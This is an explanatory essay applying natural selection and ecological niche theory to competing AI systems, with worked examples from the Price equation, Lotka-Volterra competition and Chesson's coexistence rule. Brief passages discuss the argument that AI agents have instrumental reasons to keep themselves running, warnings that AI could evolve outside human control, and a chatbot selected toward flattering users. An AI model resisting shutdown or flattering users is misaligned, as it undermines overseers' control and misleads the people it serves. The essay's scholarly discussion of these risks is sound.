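# Natural selection among competing AI systems: niche overlap, goals and superintelligence

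## What natural selection is and what it needs

Natural selection is change in a population caused by some heritable variants surviving or multiplying more than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but large populations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also multiply and vary. Developers copy a model onto thousands of servers, adjust it, release a successor and retire the old version. The systems and the companies behind them compete for computing power, electricity, customers and money. People disagree about whether this is natural selection and whether it would give future AI systems traits common among animals, such as a readiness to put their own survival first.

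The idea that machines could evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. According to the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the English writer Samuel Butler got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he landed in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he sent a letter about machines to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life and as humanity's likely successors. Butler thought that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals and plants. He compared the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ, because it had once been a flat rim for standing the pipe on a table. He noted that machines could not yet reproduce without people. In the twentieth century, researchers in artificial life let small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside computers.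 The present debate took shape when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will make AI systems selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development so far looks more like the breeding of livestock. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon be able to evolve outside human control. Boudry thought that they had overstated how near the danger is. In July they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty.

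Part of this debate concerns superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. Such a system might exist in a singleton, a world with one decision-making authority at the top that can prevent threats to its position, or in a multipolar world, which contains several powerful agents, none of which controls the rest. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. For example, a chess player may want to win for its own sake and want to keep the queen only because that helps. Self-preserving AI could arise without any selection, because an agent with almost any final goal can achieve little after someone switches it off and so has a reason to keep running. Boudry and Friederich credit this argument to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others, and set it aside to examine selection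 on its own.

### Three conditions

The most widely cited statement of what natural selection needs is by a geneticist, Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. He reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
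3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. None of them requires genes or life. Lewontin pointed out that the result would be the same whether parents and offspring resembled each other through Mendelian genes, the cell's cytoplasm or culture.

One of his examples contains no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the four building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and under some conditions a mutant multiplied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both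 doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Fitness is therefore a rate of survival and copying in a particular environment.

Scarcity is not on the list either, although Darwin came to his theory by reading Malthus on overpopulation. Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, yet the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the total. The shares of different AI models could shift in the same way while computing power is plentiful, without any model displacing another.

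Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, objected that Lewontin's third condition is too strict, because it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects the number of offspring. Similarly, if an AI model spreads this year because it writes good code, its descendants inherit that skill whether or not it still sets them apart next year.

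Godfrey-Smith also showed that counting offspring can mislead. If individuals of types A and B reproduce by splitting in two, As every day and Bs every two days, each individual has exactly two offspring, so by that count the types are equally fit. But A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of √2, about 1.41. Starting with one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days. He also considers pure culling, in which one type dies off faster and nobody reproduces. A company that retires its worst models and copies none of the rest is culling in this sense. He leans toward the view that culling is part of natural selection but is not enough for it alone.

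### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, put the logic of selection into one line around 1970. In its simple form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a population member's value for some trait, w is that member's fitness, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next. The covariance on the right measures how much fitness and the trait vary together.

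In a simple example, two variants of a model, A and B, are equally common. The trait z is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the average of z is A's share, 0.5. In the next round, three copies replace each A and one copy replaces each B, so fitness w is 3 for A and 1 for B, and average fitness is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives the change in A's share, 0.5/2 = 0.25, so A goes from 50% to 75%. Steven Frank's *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) starts from a rule that gives the same answer more directly: a type's new share is its old share times its fitness divided by average fitness, which for A is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75.

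If the fitnesses stay the same, A's share rises to 90% and then to about 96%, so its gains shrink from 25 percentage points to 15 and then to about 6. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) explains the reason, which Price himself gave. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, and as A takes over, less variance remains for selection to act on.

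The full equation has a second term, E(wΔz)/w̄, which Gardner calls transmission. It accounts for differences between parents and their offspring. If the developers retrain one in three of the new A copies in a way that removes the trait, three of every four systems in the new round descend from A, but only two of them still have the trait, and its share is back at 50%. Selection added 25 points and transmission removed 25, so the population average alone shows neither effect.

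Critics of the equation, including the economist Matthijs van Veelen, compare it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but he thinks it is useful for defining selection in full generality. That seems right. Hendrycks can fairly cite the equation as evidence that Darwinian reasoning applies beyond biology, but its use in arguments about AI is limited. It holds just as exactly when the honest models get the three copies as when the deceptive models do, so the reason A outnumbers B has to be found some other way.

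### Chance, design and progress

A change in shares may be due to luck. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A multiplies only because a popular programmer happened to try it first. A's share still rises from 50% to 75%, as before. Gardner removes chance by using each variant's expected fitness, averaged over all the ways events could have gone, and by that measure A has no advantage. Biologists can estimate expected fitness by watching many individuals or repeating an experiment. The AI industry has only one history and a handful of leading firms, so it is often hard to tell whether a design spread because it was better.

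Design is harder to separate out because it works alongside selection. Boudry and Friederich stress that engineers can foresee, imperfectly, what a change will do, and can replace a whole system at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds in small steps. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, adds that an AI system could pass on what it has learned during its lifetime and deliberately improve itself instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. None of this rules out selection. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can occur without random variation, though it explains less when variation is not random. If a laboratory's engineers build a much better coding model and everyone adopts it, selection explains why the model spread, but not why it was better.

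Whether deliberate breeding counts as "natural" selection depends on the definition. On the broad definition, which both Lewontin's conditions and Godfrey-Smith's analysis support, natural selection occurs when a farmer breeds only from the tamest animals, just as it does when a drought kills the thirstiest plants. Other writers call selection natural only when nobody chooses. Since the broad definition covers both cases, they need separate names. In breeder selection, people decide which systems to copy, while in ecosystem selection no one decides and the systems that spread best become common. The two can favor opposite traits, so a proof that AI systems undergo natural selection in the broad sense is not enough to predict what traits they will have.

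Lewontin's conditions do not support the idea that selection drives life towards higher forms. Many early predictions about machine evolution also assumed this, with machines as the next step, but Boudry and Friederich reject it as outdated. Spiegelman's mutant was better only at multiplying in the presence of one chemical. Butler was more careful than some of his successors. He noticed that machines often shrink as they develop, and expected watches to drive clocks extinct. By the same reasoning, a small, cheap language model could become far more common than a brilliant one if most buyers want cheap answers.

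### Sorting old variants and producing new ones

Selection can work quickly on a fixed set of variants. Lewontin reports that in the plant *Oenothera*, pollen carrying one form of a gene fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposed this, the weaker form would fall to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations. But selection on a fixed set only changes how common each variant is. Once the better form has completely replaced the other, the variance is zero, and so the covariance in Price's equation is zero too. If a company has ten models and trains no more, competition may leave one of them on every server, but it cannot produce a disposition that none of the ten had.

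New adaptations need new heritable variation, and a complex adaptation needs it repeatedly, with each round building on the successful variants of the last. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in outline how a machine could meet this requirement. He designed on paper an automaton that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint and then copies the blueprint. The paper *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* considers a version of this automaton with an extra part that the copying does not need. A random change to the blueprint of the copying machinery leaves the machine unable to reproduce, but a change to the blueprint of the extra part passes to all its descendants, which may then do better or worse than their rivals.

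Natural selection needs new variation, and it is not obvious where that would come from in AI. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in animal and plant cells of at most about one per ten billion base pairs copied in a generation, which supplies ample variation across large genomes and populations. Computers normally copy files without error. Boudry and Friederich therefore class most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian, because some spread more than others but they do not mutate. They criticize Hendrycks for leaving open whether variation among AI systems will come from copying errors or from designers, and whether the changes will be small or large. At present the variation comes mainly from people and the software they run, through training new models, further training existing ones, and editing their instructions. Whoever controls those steps controls which variants selection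 can act on, even if market competition then determines which ones spread.

### Candidate units of selection

In biology the unit of selection is usually the organism, but AI has several candidates. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI so broadly that its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can all evolve. Hendrycks counts reused architectures, data sets and training environments as inheritance, even when developers train the next model from scratch.

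| Unit | How it multiplies | What speeds its spread |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Operators load the same file onto more machines | Low running cost; usefulness to whoever pays for the machines |
| Training methods and data sets | Laboratories reuse them and imitate one another | Reliable results; ease of imitation |
| Prompts and personas, the texts that give a model its instructions or character | People or programs paste them into new conversations | Appeal to whoever passes them on; working with many models |
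| Agents, meaning a model with its tools, memory and instructions | Operators start more instances; an agent may start others itself | Finishing tasks; access to accounts and machines |
| Firms | They grow, and others imitate them | Revenue and investment |

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator is what copying preserves. An interactor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, interacts with its environment as a whole, and this causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For a language model, the weights are a replicator, while the interactor is often the agent, because customers judge the model, its tools and its instructions together. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh (2026) accordingly want regulators to assess the whole agentic system around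 a model for its capacity to evolve. Firms fit least well because they seldom reproduce. Boudry and Friederich follow Godfrey-Smith's view that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and they count growth without clear acts of reproduction as a marginal case.

The choice of unit changes the forecast, because a trait that helps one unit multiply can harm another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which defective particles in the cytoplasm multiply at the expense of normal ones inside a cell. A mould with only defective particles dies. Selection among particles makes the defect more common, while selection among moulds makes it rarer, and the mixture persists. In a related mutant of the mould *Neurospora*, the abnormal mitochondria take over instead.

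An AI company could be in the mould's position. Suppose its staff keep copying whichever version of a chatbot holds users' attention longest, and flattery does that best. Selection among versions then makes the chatbot more flattering. If customers tire of the flattery and leave for a rival, selection among firms works against it. But versions may be replaced every few weeks, while firms last for years, so flattery could go through dozens of rounds of selection before the company lost customers. A persona might also spread by persuading users to paste its text into other companies' models, and its spread would then depend very little on the success of either the weights or the firm.

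The units also draw on different resources. Weights need chips and electricity, a persona needs human attention, and a firm needs capital. Two chatbots on the same rented servers may therefore compete for machines even though their makers serve entirely different customers.

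## Niches, and when overlap lets one competitor displace another

Competitors often need only some of the same resources, like two chatbots that share servers but serve different customers. Ecologists have studied this kind of partial overlap in living things for about a century, and have found that whether one competitor displaces the other depends mainly on how much their needs overlap and how much better one of them is at living on the shared resources.

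### Habitat and niche

An organism's habitat is the place where it lives. Its niche consists of the resources and conditions it needs and how it uses them. The ecologist Eugene Odum compared the habitat to an address and the niche to a profession. A deer and a woodpecker may live in the same wood, but they compete very little because the deer eats leaves and the woodpecker eats insects.

According to Macmillan's *The niche is a species’ place in nature*, the American ecologist Joseph Grinnell defined a species' niche about a century ago as everything it needs from its habitat to survive and reproduce. Charles Elton then used the word for the role a species plays in its community. By the middle of the twentieth century, G. Evelyn Hutchinson had combined the two ideas. He treated each requirement, such as temperature or seed size, as an axis and defined the niche as the region in which the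 species can persist. With two axes this region is an area on a graph, and with n axes it is an "n-dimensional hypervolume".

Competition can shrink a species' niche. *Ecological niche*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, distinguishes the potential niche, which a species would fill without competitors, from the realized niche, which it fills alongside them. A bird that can eat seeds from 5 to 15 millimetres long may eat only the longest ones where another bird is better at eating the rest. So when two species in the field eat different foods, it is hard to tell whether they have no reason to compete or eat different foods because they compete.

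Ecologists originally thought of the niche as a fixed place in the ecosystem that existed before any species filled it (Pocheville, *The Ecological Niche*, 2015). Under Hutchinson's definition, a niche belongs to a particular species, so no niche can be empty. Wakil and Justus object in *The niche in niche based theorizing* (2022) that such a concept cannot explain why unrelated species in different parts of the world come to live in similar ways. The dispute matters less for two species that already live side by side, because both niches exist on either view.

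### Gause's cultures

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist G. F. Gause studied competition by growing two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, together in a glass tube. In one set of experiments he put twenty *P. caudatum* and twenty *P. aurelia* into 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution, along with bacteria that could not multiply there. Every day he replaced the liquid and added the same amount of fresh bacteria. He also removed a tenth of the culture to count the animals and then destroyed the sample, so there was always some room for new growth.

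Each species grew to a steady level when it was alone in a tube. In the shared tubes, both species grew until about the eighth day, when together they were using all the available food. After that, *P. aurelia* kept increasing while *P. caudatum* declined. Gause reports that under these conditions one species always displaced the other completely.

He also checked that food was what limited the populations. In a second medium, which suited the animals better, he doubled the concentration of bacteria, and the population of each species roughly doubled. *P. caudatum* rose from 64 to 137 units of volume and *P. aurelia* from 105 to 195. *P. aurelia* therefore produced more living matter from the same food.

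Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes cultures that contained both bacteria and yeast. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, but it persisted alongside *P. bursaria*. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* fed mainly on floating bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells. All three species had the same habitat, but the two that coexisted had different niches. This suggests that the difference in diet allowed them to coexist, but doesn't prove it, since *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* presumably differ in other ways too.

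### The competition equations

The mathematics came before the experiments. The standard equations first appeared in ecology in the 1920s, according to LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation*, and carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. They start from the growth of a single species, which multiplies quickly at first and then levels off as it fills its surroundings. The second species takes up some of the same room:

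dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two species, and dN/dt is the rate at which a population changes. The growth rate r is the rate per individual at which a species multiplies when nothing limits it. The carrying capacity K is the population size at which a species levels off when alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more individual of species 1, and α₂₁ measures the effect in the other direction. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two individuals of species 2 slow the growth of species 1 as much as one more individual of species 1 does.

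The two coefficients can be very unequal. Gause grew baker's yeast with a slower-growing yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces*, in tubes with little oxygen. Per unit of volume, the slower yeast held back the baker's yeast 3.15 times as much as the baker's yeast held back itself, while the baker's yeast held back the slower yeast only 0.439 times as much as the slower yeast held back itself. In flasks that let in more air, the coefficients were 1.25 and 0.85. A competition coefficient can therefore depend on the environment as well as on the two species.

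Both species survive if each can grow when it is rare. Suppose species 2 is alone, with a population of K₂, and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. N₁ is then close to zero, so the bracket in the first equation becomes 1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁. Species 1 increases if this is positive, that is, if α₁₂ is smaller than K₁/K₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can increase from rarity if α₂₁ is smaller than K₂/K₁. If both conditions hold, neither species disappears, because each recovers when it becomes rare. If only one holds, the species that can recover displaces the other.

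For example, suppose that species 1 reaches 120 when alone, species 2 reaches 100, and both coefficients are 0.9. If a few individuals of species 2 arrive when species 1 is at 120, they face as much competition as they would from 0.9 × 120 = 108 of their own kind. The environment supports only 100 of species 2, so they die out. If a few individuals of species 1 arrive when species 2 is at 100, they face as much competition as they would from 90 of their own kind, which leaves room for 30 more. In both cases, species 1 ends up at 120 and species 2 disappears.

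Now suppose that both coefficients are 0.5. When species 2 is rare, the burden on it is 60, which is under 100. When species 1 is rare, the burden on it is 50, which is under 120. Both can grow when rare, so both persist. The populations stop changing when both brackets are zero, so N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 120 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 100. This gives N₁ = (120 − 50)/0.75, or about 93, and N₂ = (100 − 60)/0.75, or about 53. Species 1 has the same advantage in both cases, 120 against 100, and only the overlap differs. The weaker species survives as long as the coefficients are below 100/120, or about 0.83.

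If both coefficients were 1.5, neither species could grow when rare. A few individuals of species 2 would face a burden of 180, and a few of species 1 would face a burden of 150, so whichever species became common first would keep the other out. This can happen when each species harms the other more than it harms itself, for instance by releasing a poison that it tolerates well.

None of these conditions depends on the growth rates r₁ and r₂. With both coefficients at 0.9, species 2 would still disappear even if it could multiply ten times as fast as species 1, because a species at its limit gains nothing from the ability to grow fast. Gause's animals differed in a similar way. *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934) found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* was more resistant to waste products. Fast growth helps most when a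 culture is fresh, while resistance to waste helps most once it is old and crowded.

### Measuring overlap

Competition coefficients are hard to measure outside a laboratory. In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed estimating them from what each species uses. They pictured resources along a line, such as seeds from small to large, and drew a curve for each species that shows how heavily it uses each point on the line. The competition coefficient is then the overlap between the two curves, divided by the overlap of one curve with itself:

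α = ∫U₁U₂ dR / ∫U₁² dR

R is the position on the line, for instance seed size, and U₁ and U₂ are the rates at which an individual of each species uses resources at that position. The top of the fraction is large when both species make heavy use of the same seeds. If both curves are bell-shaped with the same height and the same width w (the standard deviation), and their peaks are a distance d apart, the fraction simplifies to

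α = exp(−d²/4w²)

Suppose one bird prefers seeds 10 millimetres long and w is 2 millimetres for both birds. A competitor that prefers 12-millimetre seeds is one width away (d = w), and the overlap is 0.78. If it prefers 14-millimetre seeds, d is 2w and the overlap falls to 0.37. At 16 millimetres, d is 3w and the overlap is 0.11. The first 2-millimetre shift reduces the overlap relatively little because the curves are broad in the middle.

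The ecologist Peter Chesson put overlap and advantage into one rule. Two species coexist when

ρ < f₁/f₂ < 1/ρ

where ρ is their niche overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and f₁/f₂ is the ratio of their fitnesses. Fitness here means overall competitive ability, so the species with the higher f would win if the niches overlapped completely. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, ρ is √(α₁₂α₂₁) and the fitness ratio is (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂). When the two coefficients are equal, ρ is simply their common value and the fitness ratio is K₁/K₂. In the worked example that ratio is 1.2. With an overlap of 0.9, it would have to lie between 0.9 and 1.11, so the weaker species disappears. With an overlap of 0.5, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 allows both to survive.

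The table applies the rule to the bell-shaped curves, assuming that the carrying capacities stay at 120 and 100 as the peaks move apart.

| Distance between peaks | Overlap ρ | Upper limit on the fitness ratio (1/ρ) | Final numbers of the two species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 120 and 0 |
| w | 0.78 | 1.28 | 107 and 17 |
| 2w | 0.37 | 2.72 | 96 and 65 |
| 3w | 0.11 | 9.49 | 111 and 88 |

When their niches are three widths apart, the weaker species could survive against a competitor nine times as fit. At zero distance, a species with even the smallest advantage eventually displaces the other. If the two are also equally fit, selection favors neither and doesn't help either recover when rare, so their numbers drift by chance.

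Gause's yeasts show that competition coefficients can be unequal even when niches overlap completely. Both yeasts produce alcohol, which stops their growth. For the flasks with more air, Gause calculated that the coefficients would be 1.25 and 0.80 if alcohol were the only thing that mattered, close to the values he measured. The product of the calculated coefficients is 1, so ρ is also 1. The slower yeast did more damage per unit of volume because it made more alcohol, but alcohol limited both species. These cultures could not show one yeast displacing the other, because Gause did not renew the liquid and growth stopped.

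Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) show in *Chesson's coexistence theory* that, under Chesson's rule, nearly identical species usually cannot coexist, even though their fitnesses are nearly equal. As two species become more alike, the fitness difference shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, but the largest difference that allows coexistence shrinks with the square of that distance. Suppose the peaks are 0.2w apart and one species has an advantage of 0.8%. The rule allows an advantage of about 1%, so both survive. If the distance and the advantage are both halved, to 0.1w and 0.4%, the rule allows only about 0.25%, and the weaker species disappears.

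Barabás and colleagues also warn against treating overlap and fitness as independent. A change in how fast a species takes up food, for example, will usually alter both. A species' competitive ability can also change from place to place, depending on which competitors it meets. In a community that works like rock, paper, scissors, the rock species has an advantage over scissors and a disadvantage against paper.

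### When sharing a resource does no harm

Two species can use the same resource without competing if there is plenty of it. A fox and a rabbit in a field breathe the same air, but neither leaves the other short of oxygen. Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who argued that living things struggle over usable energy from sunlight rather than the basic chemical materials they need, which are abundant in air, water and soil. So we can't tell which species will displace another by measuring how much their use of a plentiful material overlaps.

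It can take an experiment to find out what is scarce. In the tubes with little oxygen, the yeasts were competing over how much alcohol the liquid could hold before their buds died. Yeast lives on sugar, but plenty of it remained when growth stopped. The biologist Oscar Richards had found that adding 1.2% alcohol at the start cut the maximum yeast population to 65% of its usual size. Another researcher, Klem, saw no such effect at low concentrations in a different medium. Gause repeated the test in his own medium and agreed with Richards.

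Selection can also act without any contest, as with Lewontin's two strains of bacteria in surplus broth. In the equations, this is the stage when both populations are far below their carrying capacities, so both brackets are close to 1 and each species multiplies at its own rate r. If the competition coefficients are zero, the faster species' lead is temporary. The two species in the worked example would eventually settle at 120 and 100 however fast each grew at first.

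Displacement can be slow. With both coefficients at 0.9, a rare species 2 shrinks at 8% of its maximum growth rate, because 1 − 108/100 is −0.08. If that maximum is 10% a year, the population shrinks by 0.8% a year and takes about 87 years to halve. An observer who visited twice in a decade could easily conclude that the two species were coexisting stably.

### More than two species

In larger communities, the number of species that can coexist depends on the number of limiting factors. A limiting factor is anything that affects how fast a species grows and that changes with the numbers of the species present, such as food, predators or hiding places. Barabás and colleagues restate the classic result that a stable equilibrium, where nothing fluctuates in time or space, cannot have more species than limiting factors. Two species that depend on the same single food can coexist at such an equilibrium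 only if a second factor, such as a predator, also limits them.

Plankton seem to break this rule. In 1961 Hutchinson pointed out that many species of plankton live together in small stretches of open water although they all depend on the same few resources, mainly sunlight and dissolved minerals. Ecologists call this the paradox of the plankton. It is consistent with the mathematics, but it shows that at least one of the assumptions fails in the sea. Either the community never reaches equilibrium, or it is limited by more factors than these few resources.

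Both explanations work in principle. Predators can supply a missing limiting factor. In laboratory cultures of two bacteria, one always displaced the other, but when researchers added a protozoan that ate both, the two persisted together. Fluctuations can also supply a missing factor. Some desert plants live for only one year, and their species germinate in different years. Each species does well in years when its rivals are mostly dormant, and its seeds survive the bad years in the soil. Barabás and colleagues give a more abstract example, in which one species' growth depends on the average amount of a food and another's on how much that amount varies. The average and the variation act as two limiting factors, even though there is only one food.

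The two-species rules can also fail when there are three species. In another model from Barabás and colleagues, three species are evenly spaced along a line, and each limits itself more than it limits either of the others. Under those rules, all three should coexist. But over a range of distances, the middle species can displace either neighbour when the two meet alone, yet it cannot get in once both neighbours are established, because it then competes with both. Which species survive depends on which arrived first.

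The test of growing when rare also has exceptions. Some species can multiply only above a minimum population, for example because scattered animals cannot find mates. Two such species might both fail the test and still live together indefinitely once both are common. A newcomer can also pass the test by growing well at first, then change the community so much that it dies out. Barabás and colleagues therefore consider the test most useful when there are few species or their interactions are simple.

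### Competitors that move apart

The equations treat overlap as fixed, but competitors can change. Suppose two species of finch both eat medium-sized seeds, but the first also eats small seeds and the second also eats large ones. When medium seeds run short, the birds that depend on them most are likely to starve. The survivors have smaller beaks on average in the first species and larger beaks in the second. If beak size is heritable, the next generations overlap less than their parents did. William Brown and E. O. Wilson named this process character displacement in 1956. It lets a losing competitor survive by shifting its niche.

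The classic evidence comes from the Galápagos finches. David Lack found that two species of ground finch had clearly different beak sizes on large islands where they lived together. On smaller islands with only one of the species, its beak was intermediate in size. Peter and Rosemary Grant later observed beak size changing. In a year when food was short, many medium ground finches died, and the population's beak size moved away from that of a larger finch that ate the same large seeds. Sticklebacks in Canadian lakes show a similar pattern. Where two recently evolved species share a lake, one feeds in open water and the other on the bottom. Where a lake has only one species, its body shape is intermediate.

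Many early examples did not hold up as well. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, critics pointed out that two species may differ by chance, or may have evolved their differences before they met. Researchers responded with stricter criteria. They now try to show that the difference is heritable, affects the use of a scarce resource, and arose where the species live together, though few studies meet every criterion.

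Competing species can evolve to overlap more rather than less. Pastore, Barabás and colleagues emphasise in *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences* that selection acts on traits such as beak size, not on overlap itself. A finch with an unusual beak does better only if suitable seeds are available. If nearly all the seeds on an island are the same size, two competing finch species may both become better at eating them, and their overlap will grow.

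### How well similarity predicts the outcome

For several decades ecologists hoped to find the minimum difference species need to coexist, which they called limiting similarity. In 1959 Hutchinson noticed that the feeding parts of closely related species living together often differed in size by a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. Robert May later calculated that two species were unlikely to coexist if the peaks of their resource curves were less than one curve width apart. Neither figure was a general law. Later research overturned Hutchinson's ratio, and in 2009 Peter Abrams and Claus Rueffler found no absolute limit in their models, where even very similar species could always coexist within some range of death rates.

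Chesson's rule suggests that no single figure works because how different two species must be to coexist depends on how unequal they are. In the worked example, where the carrying capacities are 120 and 100, the weaker species survives once the peaks are about 0.85w apart. With capacities of 101 and 100, about 0.2w would be enough, and with 200 and 100 it would take about 1.7w. In the wild, both the difference between species and their inequality are hard to measure. Real species also differ in several ways at once, such as what they eat, when they are active and where they live, so they may overlap almost completely in one way and hardly at all in another.

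Some field studies now estimate overlap and inequality together. *More niche partitioning than necessary for coexistence in mammal herbivore communities* measures overlap among large plant-eating mammals from chemical traces of their diets and compares it with the similarity of the species' growth rates. Species that feed in similar ways overlapped more with one another than with other species, and the animals divided up their food more than coexistence required.

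How closely two species are related is an even weaker guide. Two species of finch take more nectar on Galápagos islands without carpenter bees than on islands with them. The individual finches that drink nectar are also smaller than those that do not. Birds and insects have very different bodies and ancestors, but they can compete for the same flowers.

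## Where AI systems compete with one another and with people

AI systems and people are very different, but they use some of the same resources. The companies that build and run AI need chips, electricity, land, data, customers, investment and human attention, and people need most of these too. How much they compete depends on which resources are scarce, and for whom.

### The resources

Chips are probably the tightest limit at present. Every model runs on them, and cloud companies rent them to anyone who pays. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze puts the price of renting an Nvidia H200, a chip for AI data centres, at $100 to $200 for two days. People also need chips for their phones and laptops, and Hintze thinks that competition between AI and people for chips and energy has arguably begun. He cites a July 2026 analysis in which Deloitte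 warns that the shortage of memory chips may last until 2029. Manufacturers can increase the supply, but a new factory takes years to build.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, which is equivalent to a constant draw of 55 gigawatts in 2025. Not all of this electricity runs AI. If consumption kept growing by 17% a year, it would double every four and a half years.

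Fast growth doesn't show that electricity is the limit on AI. AI World reports an estimate for the United States by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov. They calculate that with the infrastructure of 2024, American AI systems produced about 125 tokens (word fragments) per person per day, while the available electricity could have supported about 44,500. They conclude that the number of installed chips was the limit, and they expect electricity to become the limit by around 2028. The lower figure looks doubtful, since 125 tokens is about a hundred words, less than many single chatbot answers. But even if the true output was a hundred times higher, the available electricity could have supported it.

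A national electricity surplus does little to help a town whose grid is overloaded. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes the strain on water and electricity where data centres cluster, and treats it as competition between species. On this account, data centres compete with people and animals for water and energy, and with plants for space, water and sunlight, as in Virginia, where they are replacing cornfields. Engineers can expand the supply of power and water much more easily than the supply of land.

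Data work differently because one developer's use leaves just as much for the next. Alibaba trained the smallest model in its Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens of text, and a rival could train on the same text. Two developers may therefore use exactly the same data without competing for it, just as a fox and a rabbit breathe the same air. Developers do compete for data that someone can keep private, such as hospital records or the logs of a popular chatbot. New human writing may also become scarce. Hintze notes that when models train on the output of other models for several generations, they lose what was rare in the original data, unless developers keep adding real data.

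Customers have limited budgets, but they can subscribe to two services, and a useful new product can attract money they used to spend elsewhere. Investors can likewise move money into AI from other industries, but a billion dollars that goes to one laboratory isn't available to another, or to a housing developer. Human attention has the firmest limit, because a day has only 24 hours. An hour spent with a companion chatbot can't be spent with its rivals, with friends or asleep. An agent that checks invoices overnight needs hardly any attention, so even two AI products from the same company can depend on very different resources.

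### Do the leading models share a niche?

If the leading general models do the same work for the same customers, ecologists' equations suggest that one should eventually displace the rest. That hasn't happened so far. The research institute Epoch AI found that the holder of the top capability score changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median holder kept it for about seven weeks.

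One reading of this record is that the models' niches overlap almost completely, but no lead lasts long enough for the leader to displace the others. Suppose two models each have half the market, and the better one's customer base grows 5% a week relative to its rival's. After seven weeks it has 58% of the market. If the other model then takes the lead and gains at the same rate, they are level again seven weeks later. If the first model had kept its lead for a year, it would have had 93%.

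Companies can also survive a bad spell on investors' money, much as desert plants survive a dry year as seeds in the soil. Individual versions of their AI systems have no such reserve, so companies may coexist for years while the versions they sell rapidly replace one another.

The models may instead share the market because they differ. A hospital that can't send patient records outside its walls needs an open model it can run on its own machines. A call centre wants fast, cheap answers, while a mathematician may wait an hour for a good one. MacArthur and Levins's measure of overlap can cover such differences if kinds of work replace seed sizes. Suppose customers use one model 60% for coding, 30% for writing and 10% for customer service, and use another 10%, 30% and 60% for the same tasks. Multiplying the two models' shares for each task and adding the results gives 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 =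 0.21. The first model's overlap with itself is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the overlap between the two is 0.21 / 0.46, or about 0.46. Under Chesson's rule, the weaker model survives unless its rival is more than 2.2 times as fit. For two general models with shares of 40/30/30 and 30/40/30, the overlap is 0.97, and an advantage of just over 3% is enough to displace the weaker one.

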